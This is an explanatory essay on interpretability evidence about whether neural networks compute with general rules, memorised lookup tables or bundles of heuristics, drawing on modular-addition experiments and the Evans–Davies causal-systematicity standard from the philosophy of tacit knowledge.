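# Interpretability evidence on whether neural networks implement general rules or bundles of heuristics

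## Three ways a network can get the right answers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. An automatic training process adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. People choose the examples and the training process without specifying how the network should get from a question to an answer, and nobody can simply read its method off the numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method by examining and altering the network's internal workings.

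Researchers want to know how general the recovered method is. A network that gives correct sums may be carrying out addition, recalling a stored answer for every sum it met in training, or using rules of thumb that together cover the sums anyone has tried. A good test score is compatible with all three. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut that fails when conditions change.

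### One small task, three networks

Addition modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two of these numbers by 7. For example, 2 and 3 give 5, while 5 and 4 add up to 9, which leaves 2. There are seven choices for each number, so all 49 input pairs fit in a grid of seven rows and seven columns. Three hypothetical networks each fill in this grid without a mistake.

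One of them stores a lookup table of 49 separate answers. The entry for 5 and 4 is 2, and nothing connects it to the entry for 5 and 3, or even to the entry for 4 and 5. Philosophers call the extreme version of this design "Blockhead", after a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes Blockhead as mimicking intelligence with nothing more than a massive table of inputs and outputs.

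Another network adds the two numbers and, if the total is 7 or more, subtracts 7. This general rule works for every pair.

The remaining network holds a bundle of heuristics, rules of thumb that each respond to a limited pattern in the input and favour some outputs over others. Eleven are enough for this task. Each adds one point to certain outputs whenever its pattern is present, and the output with the most points is the answer.

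| Pattern in the two inputs | Outputs that gain a point |
|---|---|
| Total is 0 or 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total is 2 or 3 | 2, 3 |
| Total is 4 or 5 | 4, 5 |
| Total is 6 | 6 |
| Total is 7 or 8 | 0, 1 |
| Total is 9 or 10 | 2, 3 |
| Total is 11 or 12 | 4, 5 |
| Total below 7, both inputs even or both odd | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Total below 7, one input even and one odd | 1, 3, 5 |
| Total 7 or more, both inputs even or both odd | 1, 3, 5 |
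| Total 7 or more, one input even and one odd | 0, 2, 4 |

For 5 and 4, the "9 or 10" heuristic gives a point each to 2 and 3, and the last heuristic in the table gives a point each to 0, 2 and 4, so 2 wins with two points. Across the grid, the right answer always gets two points and no wrong answer gets more than one. The word "total" is only shorthand for which cells of the grid a heuristic covers. The "9 or 10" heuristic responds to seven particular pairs, and no part of this network works out a total and passes it to the others.

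None of the eleven could do the task alone. This fits how *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) defines a heuristic for comparison tasks. A cue is a heuristic if a rule based on that cue alone gives the wrong answer for at least one input.

### Where the three would differ

Suppose training covered only 40 of the 49 pairs. The lookup table has no entries for the other nine, so it would get about one in seven of them right by chance. The general rule gets all nine right. The bundle's score depends on how well its heuristics cover the unseen pairs. A heuristic that formed on five of its seven pairs may or may not respond to the other two. If the heuristics cover the unseen pairs well enough, the bundle also gets all nine right, so success on new inputs is strong evidence against a lookup table but only weak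 evidence against a bundle.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, ran a larger version of this experiment. They trained small networks on tables of this kind, many of them with 97 in place of 7, and left part of each table blank. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. On division modulo 97, with half the table for training, the network was almost perfect on the training half within 1,000 training steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the blanks. The team named this late jump grokking. On a more awkward operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks had in effect memorised the training pairs and never learned to fill the blanks within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table for training. A test on the training pairs alone would have given near-perfect scores for all these networks.

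The three kinds of network also make different errors. A bad entry in a lookup table produces one wrong answer, which may be unrelated to the question. A fault in a general rule produces the same error wherever the faulty step applies. For example, a network that subtracted 6 instead of 7 would be off by one on the 21 pairs whose total reaches 7, and right on the other 28. In a bundle of heuristics, errors are concentrated where the heuristics conflict or too few of them apply.

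Sasaki and colleagues found that last pattern in language models asked which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. In this pair the larger number belongs to the smaller length. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were nearly equal, which is when the number and the unit tend to point to different answers. The team then tried to predict how strongly one model, a small version of Qwen3, favoured each answer when two metric lengths were nearly equal. The true difference between the lengths explained about 2% of the variation. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The team compared only the explanations it thought to test, and accepts that others remain possible.

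The third difference is in how the answers change when part of the mechanism is removed. Deleting one entry from the lookup table makes one pair fail. Deleting the "9 or 10" heuristic from the bundle weakens the right answer for seven pairs but doesn't eliminate it. For 5 and 4, for example, the outputs 0, 2 and 4 now tie with one point each. Disabling the adding step of the general rule makes all 49 pairs fail, but disabling only the subtraction makes 21 fail and leaves 28 correct. A general rule with more than one step can therefore fail on only some pairs, so an investigator has to check which cases fail together before attributing the failures to heuristics.

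### The parts of a network

To damage a network in a controlled way, researchers need to know what it is made of. Its basic element is the unit, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same as the activations change from input to input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds its activations to the next.

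Networks that process text receive it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and carries a set of activations, its state, from each token to the next. The state has to retain any information about an early word that matters later. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates, which are units whose activations set how much of the state to keep, overwrite or pass on. A single unit in an LSTM can hold a value across many words, such as one marking the subject of the sentence as plural.

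Current language models use a different design, the transformer, and so did Power and colleagues. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer contains two kinds of component that read from the stream and add something to it:

- Attention heads move information between tokens. A head works out how much weight each token should give to the others it can draw on, and brings over a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents.
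- The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. Its inner units are what researchers usually mean by the neurons of a transformer. Each neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by its activation.

Apart from some rescaling, the stream after any layer is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. At the end, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible output, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. A network for addition modulo 7 would have seven logits, and the points in the table above are a crude version of them. Transformers normally reach any answer by adding up small contributions, so finding many neurons that each push a little towards the right output does not by itself show that the network holds a bundle of heuristics.

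### The basic tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a subject is plural, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. A powerful enough probe may even compute the property itself rather than read it from the activations. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes of the same kind trained on random labels.

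To ablate a component, researchers remove its contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average, then record what fails. A failure shows that the network was relying on the component in that setting. If nothing fails, the network may still have been relying on it, because other components may have made up for the loss.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from the same network on a different input. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran language models on prompts such as "226 – 68 =" while inserting activations from a prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the output moved from the first prompt's answer towards the second's. Patching can show that a component carries something that affects the answer, and in which direction.

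A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, an open language model, kept 96% of the full model's performance on their measure. Barez and colleagues put the usual figure lower, at 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Finding a circuit shows which components carry out the task, but not whether they implement a rule, since a network that used a lookup table would also have a circuit.

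### A scale, with mixtures

The three imaginary networks lie on a scale set by how many pairs each part applies to. An entry in the lookup table applies to one pair, each heuristic in the bundle applies to between three and 16, and the adding step of the general rule applies to all 49. If the heuristics were narrowed until each applied to only one pair, the bundle would become a lookup table. Nikankin and colleagues place the arithmetic of language models "somewhere in the middle" and describe its heuristics as memorised rules. This is a fair description, since each heuristic is stored like a table entry but applies to many inputs.

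A network can also combine these methods, memorising some answers while still generalising. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. A random answer follows no rule, so a network can reproduce it only by storing it. In one setting, a network trained on half of all pairs, with 35% of the answers corrupted, scored close to 100% both on the training set, including the wrong answers, and on pairs it had never seen.

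The team could also tell which neurons produced the corrupted answers and which produced the true ones. In a network that has learned modular addition properly, the weights rise and fall at regular intervals, a sign of the circular method such networks use to add. Here, one group of neurons had regular weights and another did not. When the team removed neurons starting with the least regular, the network stopped giving the corrupted answers but still gave the true ones. Starting with the most regular instead lowered accuracy on new pairs but left the corrupted answers in place. When the network was trained with weight decay, which favours small weights, the irregular group almost vanished, and the network gave the true answer even to questions it had seen only with a false answer.

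Such a clean split may occur only in small networks. *Reason to Rote* (2025) looked for the same split in language models trained on reasoning problems with some noisy labels, and found that the circuits overlapped. The components for the general solution appeared to be a subset of those for the memorised exceptions, as if the memorisation were built on top of the general mechanism. In a network like that, removing components to disable the rule would also disable the exceptions.

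Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested how much different abilities of a language model with seven billion weights depend on narrowly used structure. They identified patterns in the weights that matter consistently across many texts and removed most of the rest from three layers. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original scores on tests of logical reasoning, 74–86% on questions that require remembered facts, 66–74% on arithmetic-heavy mathematics, and 3–16% on reciting memorised passages. On one word problem, it wrote out the same reasoning as before, down to the final sum of 20, 80 and 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised such sums or computes them with specialised machinery that few other tasks share. Either way, a single answer can draw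 on general and narrow mechanisms at different steps, and Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the useful question is which kind of mechanism handles a given task in a given model.

Researchers have pursued that question furthest in four cases. For small networks trained on modular addition, they have reverse-engineered the computation from input to output. For subject-verb agreement in language models, much of the evidence comes from ablating single units of an LSTM. In the third case, they probed and edited a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, and later analysed it neuron by neuron. Neuron-level analysis is also the main method for the fourth case, arithmetic in large language models. Tests of behaviour on unusual inputs come last because their results are easier to interpret once something is known about the mechanism. Comparing such different evidence requires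 a common standard. The philosophy of tacit knowledge offers one called causal systematicity, which is met when the cases that fall under a rule share one internal cause.

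## The causal-systematicity standard

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine raised a problem for Noam Chomsky's account of language, and the same problem applies to neural networks. Chomsky held that people can speak because they have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules, which they follow but usually cannot state. Quine pointed out that different sets of rules can describe the same behaviour equally well. If a speaker cannot report any of them, what could make it true that one set guides the speaker and the others only fit the behaviour?

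Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs to illustrate the problem. Its correct answers fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, and the rule that slit pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule its behavior fits, but not what causes that behavior. For the 49 sums modulo 7, even a test like this is impossible, because a complete lookup table and a network that adds give the same answer to every possible input.

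### A language of 100 sentences

Gareth Evans answered Quine in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) using a tiny language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The names *a* and *b* stand for John and Harry. The predicate *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

One theory of this language lists 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence. Another theory has 20 axioms, one for each word. The axiom for *a* is that *a* denotes John. The axiom for *F* is that a sentence joining *F* to a name is true exactly when whatever the name denotes is bald. Together, these two axioms entail that *Fa* is true exactly when John is bald. The axiom for *a* is also used to derive the meanings of *Ga* and eight other sentences. Both theories give the right meaning for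 every sentence, so nothing in a competent speaker's use of the language favours one over the other.

Evans proposed that the list and the word-by-word theory differ in what they imply about the speaker's internal states. Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that Evans treated tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, in which each disposition requires a real state that causes the behaviour. A speaker with tacit knowledge of the list has 100 such states, while one with tacit knowledge of the word-by-word theory has 20. In the second case, two states, one for the name and one for the predicate, explain the reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps to explain the reactions to ten sentences.

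The two theories therefore predict different patterns of learning and loss. A speaker with 20 states who has met *a* in some sentences and *F* in others should understand *Fa* on first hearing it. If an injury destroys the state for *a*, the speaker should lose the ten sentences containing *a* and keep the other 90. Losing the states for both *a* and *F* should remove 19 sentences, since *Fa* contains both. A speaker with 100 separate states could lose any sentence on its own, and it would be a coincidence if the missing ones were exactly those containing *a*. Evans thought a good neurophysiological account would settle which theory is right, but Wright thought the evidence from learning and loss had to come first, because it would decide which neurophysiological account to accept.

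### Davies's definition

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general condition in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987). If the derivations of several results in a theory use the same axiom, the system must have a causal common factor, meaning one internal state or mechanism that helps produce all the corresponding outputs. Miller calls this the mirror constraint in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997). In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994), Heal explains that it requires a separate element inside the person for each proposition of the theory, and a causal pattern among the elements that duplicates the logical pattern among the propositions.

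Davies saw that patterns of loss could mislead. He imagined a speaker whose memory is a lookup table, a ten-by-ten grid with the meaning of one whole sentence in each cell. The cells need nutrients, which reach them along the rows and columns. If the supply to the *a* row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences containing *a* together, just as if they had lost a single state for *a*. In Thornton's retelling (2020, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*), Davies thought the problem was that this causal structure is not sensitive to the information in the cells, because the nutrients keep the row alive whatever it contains.

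His remedy was to consider revision as well as loss. Suppose the speaker learns, from a conversation about baldness, that *a* now stands for Mary. If a single state for *a* underlies all ten sentences, *Ga* will now mean that Mary is happy, and the other eight will change in the same way. In the grid, only the cell for *Fa* changes. Thornton doubts that this solves the problem, because someone might invent an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision, such as a device that rewrites the rest of a row whenever one cell changes. But to work correctly, the device would have to find the part of each entry that concerns John and replace only that part, and it is hard to see what more a shared state for *a* would do.

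The grid matters for neural networks because ablation tests for loss. If ten related answers fail when researchers remove a component, the component may carry the information those answers share, or the network may just need it to function, as an organism needs nutrients. Researchers have better evidence that the component carries the shared information if changing its activation makes all ten answers wrong in the same systematic way.

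### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

Davies's 1987 paper has the subtitle "Can a 5% Difference Matter?", which refers to a choice between 20 axioms and 21. In the 20-axiom theory above, each predicate's axiom both gives the predicate's meaning and fixes what happens when the predicate joins a name. In the 21-axiom theory, the axiom for *F* is only that an object satisfies *F* exactly when it is bald. One further axiom is that a sentence joining a name to a predicate is true exactly when the object the name denotes satisfies the predicate. The derivation for *Fa* therefore needs three axioms instead of two.

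| Theory | Axioms | Sentences that depend on each axiom |
|---|---|---|
| List | 100, one for each sentence | 1 |
| Combination built into the predicates | 20, one for each word | 10 |
| Separate axiom for combination | 21, one for each word and one for combination | 10 for each word, 100 for combination |

By Davies's condition, a speaker who tacitly knows the 21-axiom theory must have one more causal common factor, which helps to produce the understanding of all 100 sentences. Loss is poor evidence for this factor, because a speaker who lost it would understand none of the sentences, but neither would a speaker who had gone deaf. Davies therefore relied on revision here too. Suppose people begin to use these sentences about the past, so that *Fa* comes to mean that John was bald, and a speaker learns this from sentences containing *F*. If the speaker had a single state for combination,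 shared by all the predicates, they would also start to understand *Ga* as meaning that John was happy. If each predicate had its own combining step, only the speaker's understanding of the ten sentences containing *F* would change.

The same choice arises for any rule that treats some cases differently from others. A network for addition modulo 7 could have one adding step for all 49 pairs, followed by a subtraction for the 21 pairs whose total is 7 or more. It could instead have two separate mechanisms, one that adds the 28 pairs with smaller totals and another that adds and subtracts for the other 21, and still give the same outputs. Shifting the adding step by one would change all 49 answers in the first network, but doing so in one mechanism of the second would change only 28 or 21. Both networks add, and neither holds a lookup table, but only the network with a single adder has a causal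 common factor for addition across the whole domain. A rule that verbs agree with their subjects could likewise depend on one mechanism for number or on separate mechanisms for singular and plural.

### Three constraints on networks

In 1990, Davies applied his account to neural networks in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*. "Connectionist" is the older term for research that uses neural networks as models of the mind. He placed tacit knowledge of a rule between mere conformity to the rule and explicit knowledge of it. A system conforms to a rule when its inputs and outputs fit the rule, as the cat-and-dog network conforms to several. A system has explicit knowledge when it contains a statement of the rule and consults it. Budding's example is Cyc, an expert system whose programmers gave it a large store of written facts and rules. A system with tacit knowledge contains no such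 statement, but its causal structure matches the structure of the rule, which mere conformity doesn't require.

Davies set three constraints. Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do, by the ordinary conventions of language. This makes it possible to group inputs by what they mean, for example all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, however they are worded.
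- **Causal systematicity.** For a group of input-output transitions with a common pattern, Davies asked whether some mechanism "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". In the imaginary network, one mechanism would lie behind every answer about the Eiffel Tower and another behind every answer about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would fail.
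- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with the same meaning must share a physical property that engages the common mechanism. Davies used "syntactic" for properties of this kind, not for grammar. A unit that is active for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and for no others, would provide one.

Following Davies, Budding does not require the causal common factor itself to have a meaning, and notes that some intricate causal structures might be describable only in a specialised scientific or technical vocabulary. A component that researchers cannot interpret may therefore still meet the standard if they can show which answers depend on it and how.

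### Systematic relative to a pattern

Under Davies's definition, a process is causally systematic only relative to a particular pattern. Of the three imaginary networks for addition modulo 7, even the lookup table is systematic relative to "patterns" with one instance each. The bundle of heuristics is systematic relative to narrow patterns such as "the total is 9 or 10", for which a single heuristic is the causal common factor. Only the network with the general rule is systematic relative to addition across the whole grid.

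The bundle has much the same structure as a speaker of Evans's language. Every sentence of that language engages one state for a name and one for a predicate. Similarly, every pair of inputs engages exactly two of the 11 heuristics, one that responds to the size of the total and one that responds to whether the inputs are odd or even. The heuristics can serve as axioms, since the two that a pair engages have only the right answer in common. By Davies's standard, this network has tacit knowledge of an 11-axiom theory of the 49 sums, but not of addition modulo 7 as one procedure, because it has no adding step that mediates all 49 answers.

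Almost any trained network will therefore have causal common factors of some kind. To show that it has a general rule, researchers need to find a causal common factor that covers the rule's whole domain. Showing that it has only a bundle of heuristics is harder. They need to show that its causal common factors cover narrower patterns and that no wider one exists, but a failed search might only mean that they looked in the wrong place.

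Contributing to many answers is not enough for a component to meet the standard. The final step in which a transformer converts the residual stream into logits contributes to every answer, but it explains none of the differences between sums and sentences. Davies's wording excludes this step by requiring a causal explanation that corresponds to the pattern. Budding goes further and expects the causal common factor for one kind of transition to play no part in any other. Taken strictly, this would disqualify most components of real networks, which, as Budding acknowledges, often contribute to several unrelated processes. A less demanding test is whether the component's contribution varies with the property used in the rule, such as the total of two numbers, regardless of what else the component does.

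### Whether a distributed network can qualify

Davies doubted that the neural networks of his time could meet his standard more than approximately. Budding reconstructs his argument as one about distributed representation, in which a network represents an item by a pattern of activation across many units rather than by a dedicated unit.

1. A network has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a causal common factor mediates all the transitions that fit the rule.
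2. One mechanism can handle all the inputs with a certain meaning only if those inputs share a physical property that engages it.
3. In a distributed network, the pattern of activation for an item varies with its context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee".
4. Inputs about coffee therefore have no single pattern of activation in common.
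5. Without a shared property, different inputs about coffee may engage different mechanisms, so the network does not strictly have tacit knowledge of a rule about coffee.

The claim about context comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1988 used the term "dimension shift" for the move from describing a system by its concepts to describing it by units that stand for no concept on their own. If the various patterns for coffee are similar enough, the network will still behave almost as if it had a single state for coffee, and a rule about coffee will approximately describe its behaviour. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) calls Smolensky's position "Newtonian". On this view, a theory made of rules describes an idealised subset of the network's behaviour, but the network's tacit knowledge of those rules does not explain that behaviour. The paper contrasts this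 with a "rogue" model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the rules. The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on partly corrupted sums come close to the rogue model, since one group of neurons supported the true answers and another supported the false ones.

Budding accepts the first two constraints but weakens the third, which requires an identical shared property. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates, and words with similar meanings get similar coordinates. According to Budding, inputs with similar meanings need only lie close together in this space, because nearness tends to make the model process them in the same way. Budding concludes that some language models meet all three constraints, based mainly on experiments in which researchers edited a stored fact.

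The philosopher David Chalmers anticipated this reply in his notes *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*. He argued that connectionist representations are never atomic. Because each one is spread over many units, it has an internal form, which can reflect aspects of meaning beyond how a phrase is put together from its parts.

Budding concedes too much in one respect. A standard transformer looks up each token's starting values in a fixed table, so the token for "coffee" begins with the same list of numbers in both phrases, apart from any adjustment for its position. Context changes these numbers only once attention heads add information from other tokens. Before the first attention layer, two inputs that contain the same word can therefore share exactly the kind of property Davies asked for. Nearness is needed when the wording differs, as with "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron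 tower on the Champ de Mars".

For those cases, nearness is neither sufficient nor necessary for two inputs to engage the same mechanism. Suppose that two units represent coffee, with activations (3, 1) in one context and (1, 3) in another. A later unit adds the two numbers and stays at zero unless the sum exceeds 3.5. It responds identically to both patterns but does not respond to (3, 0.5), even though (3, 0.5) is much closer to (3, 1) than (1, 3) is. "Paris" and "Berlin" occur in similar sentences and are likely to have similar embeddings, yet a network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower has to distinguish them.

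The same example exposes a weak step in Davies's argument, because patterns can vary and still have a property in common. The activations in both coffee patterns sum to 4, and this sum is a physical property that determines what the later unit does. A distributed network can therefore meet the strict version of the syntactic constraint, though a particular network may not. The shared property has to be one that some mechanism in the network responds to, because any collection of patterns has something in common under a contrived enough description.

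Nearness also needs an explanation. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, argued that standard feedforward and recurrent networks cannot support strong systematicity, a demanding form of generalisation, when they receive each constituent as a local vector. In a local vector each item has its own unit, so no item resembles any other. The networks that Power and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic also received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so any useful similarity between numbers had to develop during training. Nearness may then result from the network having found the pattern, so it would be circular to assume that nearness is why the network treats the inputs alike. Budding grants that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. Researchers have to intervene to establish whether similar inputs share a mechanism, and they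 have to do so separately for each network and pattern.

### The lookup-table objection

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought*, objects that if Davies's argument about coffee is correct, the criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables. Both fail it, the lookup table because each answer has its own cause and the network because its representations vary with context. But a distributed network can often handle new inputs, which a lookup table cannot, and a criterion for knowledge of rules ought to reflect this difference.

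Schröder's remedy is a modified reading of causal systematicity, based on the idea that several dispositions can share a categorical base, the underlying structure that gives an object its dispositions. The structure of a pane of glass, for example, makes it both breakable and transparent. A network's dispositions to answer could similarly rest on one set of weights, which distinguishes such a network from a table with independent entries. But the reading needs some further restriction, because every answer a network gives depends on its weights, including memorised ones. Doshi and colleagues' networks stored their corrupted sums in the same kind of weights as the true ones.

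Schröder's grouping follows only if a network either passes or fails outright. Since the standard is relative to patterns, a simpler solution is to ask which patterns a network is systematic relative to. A lookup table has causal common factors only for single cases, while a distributed network may have them for larger groups of cases, even if none covers the whole domain. Where the sharing is only partial, researchers can report how much of the behaviour a component accounts for. The drawback is that the standard no longer gives a yes or no answer, so researchers must decide how close to complete the coverage has to be before a network counts as having a general rule.

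Schröder also argues that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support the inference from causal systematicity to a language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking works on sentence-like symbols in the head. The two-unit example supports this criticism, because a sum of 4 is enough to engage a shared mechanism without resembling a word or a sentence. Evidence that a network has a general rule is therefore not evidence that it manipulates symbols as a conventional computer program does.

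### Wright's objections

Before Davies gave his definition, Wright had criticized Evans by asking why anyone should prefer the word-by-word theory to the list of 100 sentences plus some plain causal claims. One such claim is that a single brain state plays a part in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. The list and the causal claims would together account for all the evidence from learning and loss, so an axiom about what *a* denotes seems unnecessary.

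Thornton reports Wright's related complaint that the causal structure might be sensitive only to the forms of words and not to their meanings. In Thornton's account, Miller replied that if a theory is acceptable only when it yields the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning, however its axioms are phrased. The axioms also have a practical use. If the speaker learns an eleventh name, which stands for Mary, the word-by-word theory predicts that the speaker will understand ten new sentences and what each will mean. The list doesn't cover those sentences until someone extends it. Similarly, the claim that a component of a network carries the total of two numbers is stronger than the claim that 49 answers depend on that component, because the first claim predicts how the answers will change when researchers change the component's activation.

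Wright also noticed that the theory had 21 axioms, but Evans mentioned only 20 states. On Evans's account, someone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already understands how they combine, so the axiom for combination has nothing left to describe. Yet the theory cannot derive any sentence's meaning without that axiom. Davies's comparison of theories with 20 and 21 axioms answers this objection by giving the extra axiom its own causal common factor, with a distinct pattern of revision.

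Another objection was that Evans's definitions are circular. He defined tacit knowledge of a name by what the speaker would understand if they tacitly knew the predicates, and tacit knowledge of a predicate by what the speaker would understand if they tacitly knew the names. Wright accepted that this reflects how people ordinarily think about understanding a word, but wanted a better account of what each disposition is. Davies's version is less vulnerable to this objection, because an investigator can look for a state that helps explain the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences containing *a* without first defining the states for the predicates.

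Wright's own proposal started with the example of homing pigeons. To explain how they find their way, a theorist would first write a program that could guide a device home using the cues available to a pigeon, and would then investigate how the pigeon's body carries out that program. The pigeon's states would not have to match the program's axioms one to one. Miller argues that this proposal presupposes Evans and Davies's account instead of replacing it. Quine's challenge shows why it might, since many different programs would bring the pigeon home, and without some match between a program's structure and the causes inside the pigeon, nothing determines which one it is running.

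### Whether it is knowledge

Heal worries that the standard is too easy to meet. She imagines a person who carries a spare heart and unknowingly uses it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. When asked about someone who has just climbed three flights of stairs, the person subjects the spare heart to similar conditions and reports the result. The heart's size, layout and muscle tone each affect a whole family of predictions, and changing any one of them alters only that family. Heal concludes that, by Davies's definition, the person has a tacit theory of the heart simply by having a heart to consult.

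Heal was concerned with whether people understand each other by applying a theory or by simulating one another. The causal-systematicity standard is awkward for that debate because it would make simulation a kind of theory. This is less of a problem when comparing rules with heuristics. If a network used a working model of an adding machine for every sum, its answers would share a cause across the whole domain, and the method would be just as general if we called it a simulation.

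Others doubt that any such structure counts as knowledge. Evans himself contrasted tacit knowledge with belief. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief to avoid it, protect their family, harm an enemy, or build up immunity with small doses, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid the substance can only avoid it. Tacit knowledge of an axiom resembles the rat's state because it is used only to speak and understand one language. Evans described it as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, all sides agree that knowledge of this kind would differ importantly from ordinary knowledge.

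Thornton draws a stronger conclusion from Evans's contrast. Evidence from learning, loss and revision may narrow down which theory matches a speaker's causal structure, but the speaker still has no grasp of the axioms and cannot offer them as reasons, so for Thornton "it isn't any form of knowledge". Budding sets this question aside and uses the term only for the causal structure. That use is also safer for neural networks, because researchers can find out whether 49 answers share one cause without deciding whether the network knows anything. Thornton does not dispute that such causal structures exist or that evidence can distinguish between them.

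## Turning the standard into tests on a trained network

Davies defined a causal common factor but gave no procedure for finding one in a trained network, where thousands of components may contribute to every output. Researchers can turn his definition into four questions that experiments can answer.

| Question | How to measure it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage.** Does one component take part in all the transitions the rule covers? | Alter the component and count the cases whose output changes | Davies's 1990 definition |
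| **Uniform effect.** Does changing the component change all those transitions in the way the rule predicts? | Work out each new output from the rule and count the matches | Davies's 1987 test of revision |
| **Specificity.** Does the change leave other transitions alone? | Run inputs outside the rule and count the outputs that stay the same | Implicit in Davies, explicit in Budding |
| **Sufficiency.** Does the component account for most of the performance? | Let only this component respond to the property used in the rule, and count the answers that stay right | An addition that makes the standard measurable |

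Suppose researchers find the adding step in a network that applies the general rule for addition modulo 7, and raise that step's output by one. All 49 answers should go up by one, with 6 becoming 0, and outputs for prompts unrelated to sums should stay the same. Coverage alone is weak evidence, as Davies's example of the grid and its nutrients showed.

It makes sense to test how specific a change's effects are, rather than how specific a whole component is. A layer may help with both addition and spelling, but a well-chosen change to its activations may affect only addition.

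Davies's definition has no sufficiency condition. A network could store all 49 answers in a table and also have a weak adder that gives the right output an extra tenth of a point. The adder takes part in every transition and responds to changes as the rule predicts, but the stored answers decide the output, so the network contains a general rule without relying on it.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

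The most direct test of uniform effect is the interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching described in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Researchers write down a proposed algorithm with named intermediate variables and align each variable with a part of the network that might hold its value. They then run the network on a base input while replacing one part's activations with those from a source input. The output should match what the algorithm gives on the base input when the corresponding variable takes its value from the source. If this holds for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description with a matching causal structure.

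Their example is an imaginary network that adds three single-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two and then adds the third. For the base input 1, 2, 3, the answer is 6. For the source input 4, 5, 6, the first two numbers add up to 9 and the answer is 15. Putting the 9 into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12, which differs from both answers. If a part of the network holds the sum of the first two numbers, patching it from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 12.

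However, this swap alone does not show what the part holds. A part that held the sum of the last two numbers would also produce 12, because 5 + 6 from the source plus 1 from the base is 12. A less regular source input, such as 4, 6, 9, distinguishes all the possibilities.

| What the patched part holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
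| First number | 9 | 9 |
| Second number | 9 | 10 |
| Third number | 9 | 12 |
| Sum of first and second | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of first and third | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of second and third | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 19 |

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this percentage as a measure of approximate fit. Because it combines coverage with uniform effect, it may not distinguish a rule that fails at random from one that never applies to a fifth of the domain.

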